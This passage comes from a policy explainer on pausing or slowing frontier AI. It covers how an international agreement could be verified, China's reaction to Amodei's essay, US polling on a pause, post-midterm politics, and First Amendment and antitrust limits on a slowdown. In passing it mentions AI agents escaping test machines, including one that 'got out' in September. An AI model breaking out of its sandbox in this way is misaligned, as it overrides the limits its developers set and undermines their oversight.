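| Check how companies use them | Inspect and monitor data centres | High |
| | Build limits into the chips | Low |
| | Monitor jobs with software | Low |
| Control research | Keep track of key researchers | High |
| | Define the forbidden research | Medium |
| | Monitor researchers' computers and work | Medium |

Most of the plans they examined rely on at least some measures that are far from ready. If governments had to act before better tools existed, they could use crude ones. The AI Futures Project suggests that each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. Barnett and colleagues also describe a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Rivals could verify it from outside, because satellites and electricity use show whether a factory is running, but it would leave all existing chips in use.

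An agreement also needs a response to cheating. The draft by Scher and colleagues starts with sanctions and visa bans, and allows countries to disrupt a dangerous project if those fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes no treaty and relies instead on each power's threat to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. Either plan could require one nuclear power to attack another's data centres, perhaps on uncertain evidence. The two leading countries would also have to bring in everyone else. Scher and colleagues think that a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would last only a couple of years before the next country caught up.

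### Research that leaves no trace

The weakest part of the agreement is probably its control of research. Inspectors can look for chips, but a better training method may begin as one person's idea. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and rely on interviews, whistleblowers and other checks. Whistleblowers are most useful where they can speak safely, so they would probably be less useful in China than in the United States.

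The high grade for keeping track of researchers also offers limited reassurance. It means that governments have the technology to follow people, but they could do so without learning what those people have discovered. An inspector who interviewed a hundred engineers might learn that none had joined a secret project and still miss a new algorithm that one of them had tested on a small, legal model.

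A hidden discovery would weaken the controls on chips too. A country that secretly found a method ten times as efficient would need to hide only a tenth as many chips. Unless inspectors could detect such discoveries, the countries would have to keep lowering the limit on compute as a precaution, which would increasingly burden ordinary users.

Stricter monitoring could also be abused. Barnett and colleagues' list of measures includes tracking researchers' locations and employers and monitoring their computer use. A government could use the same system against scientists who criticised it, or to find out what its rivals' companies were working on. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that if governments wait until dangerous AI is in use, they will need far more intrusive measures, which might not work at all.

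Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement they propose could help authoritarian governments and leak sensitive information, though they think the risk of authoritarianism is greater on the present course. Leaks are a particular problem for the United States, because an inspector with access to American data centres might learn methods that Chinese companies lack. Another possible difficulty is that, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, competitors are more likely to cut corners when they know more about each other's progress. Inspectors would ideally confirm that a country had stopped without revealing how far it had got.

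### China's answer

Amodei's September essay asked for China's cooperation in slowing AI, but warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad.

Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing would naturally wonder what cooperation on safety meant if the United States was also restricting China's access to compute,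 according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

These replies are directed more at the terms of the proposal than at the idea of slowing down. China hasn't publicly offered to slow down either. At a summit in Washington later that month, President Xi Jinping said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Chinese officials did not publicly describe their position that way. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

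Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, while China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement on military decisions doesn't limit the training of any model.

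The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had urged the United States to use the talks to discuss slowing AI development, though it did not expect a treaty. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan called any AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Basic questions about even the incident channel were unresolved before the Shenzhen meeting. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether the text defined an incident and who would answer at each end. If both countries paused, they would need to answer the same questions, because each would have to report suspected cheating to the other and decide what counted as proof.

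## Could such a law be passed and survive in court?

A law slowing AI research would need either President Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. Companies would almost certainly challenge it in court. Polls suggest most Americans would support a slowdown, but the results depend heavily on the question's wording.

### What Americans say they want

In late September 2026, Quinnipiac asked people to choose among four options for what American AI companies should do. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. The most popular choice was to slow down. Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the figures for the other two options, and 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전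 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* gives the sample.

Other pollsters asked about a pause without offering a milder option. For *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, Verasight told respondents that "some experts have proposed a temporary pause" on AI "that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place". Data for Progress, a progressive firm, asked about the Sanders–Casar proposal a few days after its announcement. It found majority support in both parties, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

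A third group of questions doesn't mention a pause. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked about companies building superintelligence, which the firm defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* deals only with speed, as does the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which covers an AP-NORC poll.

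| Pollster | Sample and date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September 2026 | Four options for the pace of AI | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% speed up |
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
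| Verasight | 1,509 adults, 30 July–4 August 2025 | Temporary pause until stronger regulations | 67% favour, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered voters, late September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| AP-NORC | US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Pew | US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | Speed of AI development | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |

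About two-thirds of people support a pause when the alternative is no pause, but less than a third do when they can choose a slowdown instead. The samples differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. More than half of those who support a pause would apparently prefer something milder, which puts them closer to Amodei than to Sanders. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

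People seem to pay little attention to how a pause would end. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Verasight found about the same support for a pause until regulations are in place, though proving safety could take decades longer. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, from the advocacy group AIPI, got 81 percent support for regulation in states with competitive Senate races by making "no regulation" the alternative, which only 6 percent chose.

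The wording of a poll also affects how worried people appear to be about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But in an October poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

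The Hugging Face breach doesn't seem to have changed many minds about speed, since Pew's result in February was almost the same as AP-NORC's in September. The two parties differ less on this than on many subjects. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose "too fast". Quinnipiac found 86 percent support for independent safety standards even if they slowed development, but 69 percent also thought it important to keep competing with China. A pause might force many of the same people to choose between safety and competition.

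### Who wants a slowdown, and who doesn't

Axios reported that Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He argues that AI could act independently of human control once it is smarter than people, and he wants an agreement with China, which he compares to Reagan's nuclear treaty with Gorbachev. Some populists on the right share his distrust of AI companies. The Los Angeles Times reported that Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, attended the same AI conference as Sanders in September. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said he didn't want Floridians to become "road kill" in the AI revolution, but his measures concern privacy, insurance and data centres, not research.

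Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, which goes much further than the employees' July letter. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that people shouldn't gamble on the outcome. An engineer at Google DeepMind, Swante Scholz, who was speaking only for himself, thought the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

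The heads of these companies want to slow AI development but not stop it. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. According to Common Dreams, he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI replied that nothing in Amodei's plan would keep AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

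Most leading Democrats have been cautious about a pause. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that the party's possible presidential candidates were avoiding the subject. A month later, two of them, Governors Wes Moore and Gavin Newsom, announced measures on regulation and oversight but no pause.

Trump opposes a legal slowdown because he expects AI to make the country rich and fears that China would take the lead. He promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry, according to Townhall, and later said he was "100% in favor" of superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. On 29 September he announced a voluntary agreement with about 20 technology executives. Independent reviewers would evaluate their companies' models, and the companies would meet regularly to discuss good practice.

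ITIF, a technology policy think tank, has long argued that governments should respond to demonstrated harms instead of hypothetical ones. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center argued more specifically in The Blaze that the recent incidents came from faults companies can fix, such as test machines that should have had no internet access. This is a good argument for better engineering, but OpenAI had just finished strengthening its defences when another agent got out in September.

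### California's earlier attempt

California's SB 1047 shows how hard it was to pass even a much weaker law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down. The bill would also have banned the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

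OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in Congress. Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That is as much an argument for a broader law as for no law. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's weaker bill, SB 53.

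### What the midterms changed

Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026, when Democrats took both chambers. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, counts 256 Democrats in the House and 55 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic party would need five Republicans. To override a veto with every member voting, it would need 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives. That much Republican support is conceivable for compulsory testing, but very hard to imagine for the Sanders–Casar bill.

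In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) predicts that Congress will require testing and approval of the most powerful models in the first few months of 2027, and thinks the Republicans' election defeat could persuade Trump to sign. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more doubtful, partly because Democrats are divided over licences, charters and liability. It rates chip export controls and children's online safety as the most likely to pass. Neither article predicts a general pause on training.

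The new majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's consent. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

AI decided few votes in the midterm election. In an October New York Times/Siena poll, less than 1 percent of the electorate considered AI and data centres the most important issue, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*. But when exit pollsters asked how much the subject mattered, 56 percent of voters called it a crucial or major factor, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

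Campaign money came from both sides of the industry. Public First, which favours regulation and has Anthropic's backing, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it supported won. Many of those winners were in safe seats, so its higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence. In June it helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a primary, though Public First spent almost twice as much to support him.

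### Votes on data centres

More than 30 local ballot measures to restrict data centres passed in November. Twenty-one were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. They are poor evidence of support for restricting research, because people often object to data centres for other reasons. In one poll only 14 percent gave negative views of AI itself as their top concern, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*. Electricity costs and water stood out as reasons in a March Quinnipiac survey, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*.

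These votes could still slow research by limiting compute. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office presented a national freeze as a pause in AI development in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, also backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. A data-centre moratorium therefore has supporters that a ban on training lacks, but a senator who votes for it to keep electricity bills down has no obvious reason to vote for limits on algorithms.

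### Do large companies want rules that shut out rivals?

Will Thibeau, a former executive at the software company Palantir, says Anthropic and OpenAI support rules that startups can't afford, which would entrench a "duopoly". Economists use the term "regulatory capture" when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. The danger is real because many compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. If audits and lawyers cost $20 million a year, that is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million.

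Large companies can benefit from a rule without having sought it for that reason. Better evidence of that motive would be a company lobbying to remove exemptions for small developers, or asking for a licence that only it could easily get. After the rule took effect, economists could check whether fewer new developers entered the market and whether prices rose. The public evidence on exemptions mostly suggests the opposite motive, since the framework Anthropic proposed in June would have exempted small developers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, though he withdrew a further $25 million donation in September.

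Charlie Bullock makes a different accusation, with better evidence. He points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. That suggests Anthropic is trying to avoid strict rules for itself, despite what its chief executive writes. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear a third outcome, in which regulators can't tell how dangerous a model is and companies continue dangerously with a "stamp of approval".

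Some proposals would favour established companies, whatever the motives behind them. Under the Sanders–Casar pause, existing models could apparently stay on sale while newcomers couldn't train comparable ones. The federal charter that followed would suit companies with large legal departments, and a freeze on construction would make existing data centres more valuable. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would instead hold back the leaders while others caught up. The AI Futures Project's rule that companies publish their safety research would also help smaller rivals.

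### When code counts as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects publication much more strongly than the use of machines. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means blocking speech before it is published. A law against publishing training methods would therefore be harder to defend than a law against training runs.

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program, and sued. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him two to one. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence. But the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case,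 and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The opinion is therefore not binding on any court, although another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, used his website to post a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. In 2001, the federal appeals court in New York accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting it, because Congress had targeted what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed. Courts accept this kind of restriction if it serves a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

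A paper that explains a training method in words and equations would have the strongest protection. The code for a training run both explains the method and carries it out, so either case could apply. Weights look more like Corley's program, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation, though researchers learn from studying them. No appeals court has decided whether publishing weights is protected speech. Whether a model's answers are speech is also unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output is speech.

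### The hydrogen-bomb article

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish Howard Morland's explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government sued, and a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked the article. Warren used a version of the argument from irreversible harm, reasoning that wrongly blocking the article would deprive readers of some information for a time, while wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war.

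The order lasted about six months. Then a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled. The case shows that one judge was willing to block publication to prevent a catastrophe, but the ruling doesn't bind other judges. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't met the heavy burden of justifying a ban. The collapse of the *Progressive* case suggests that courts couldn't suppress a training method for long if several laboratories had discovered it.

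Warren relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which has no equivalent for AI. The act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons "restricted data" from the moment anyone thinks of it, unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the rule can cover a private citizen who never saw a secret document. No appeals court has decided whether the rule is constitutional. Congress could write a similar one for AI algorithms, but it would be much harder to justify, because bomb designs have few civilian uses, whereas the methods used to train a dangerous model may also be used to train a useful one.

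### Training runs and chips

Limits on chips or training runs would probably survive more easily, because they regulate conduct. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card in protest, because the government had reasons to protect the cards that had nothing to do with his message. A limit of 10^25 operations on a training run would likewise apply regardless of the model's output. Companies could reply that training creates information, and cite a 2011 decision in which the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech. But the government already restricts who may work with anthrax, even though those experiments also produce information. The government seems to have the better argument, but no appeals court has ruled on a compute threshold.

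The law would be harder to defend if it depended on what a model might say. One of the Sanders–Casar precursors is an ability to deceive people, so a company could argue that the bill regulates content. Judges could also find the definition of superintelligence too vague, because a criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. Judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, so the new department couldn't settle the meaning by itself.

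Companies might also demand compensation for data centres that a pause left idle. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically entitle landowners to payment, but it suggested that halts of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. No court has applied this reasoning to AI, and a pause with no end date would be harder to defend than the Lake Tahoe halt.

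### Agreements between companies

A company can slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November. If it agrees with its competitors to slow down, it risks breaking the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering any justification for it, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

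Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust charge. In the 1970s a society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978. It held that competitors can't defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that this argument should be made to Congress. Antitrust law can also cover agreements about research. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled without a trial.

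Shared safety tests would carry less antitrust risk, because courts generally weigh the benefits of industry standards against the harm to competition. An agreement on when to start the next training run would be much riskier, but no court has decided such a case. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would sue, although a favourable answer wouldn't stop customers from suing. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence for some agreements that the government sponsors and supervises, but the current administration would have to be willing to sponsor one.

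Courts protect companies' joint appeals to the government, even when the companies hope the resulting law will hurt their rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore lawfully ask Congress to slow them both down, even if they couldn't lawfully agree between themselves to slow down.
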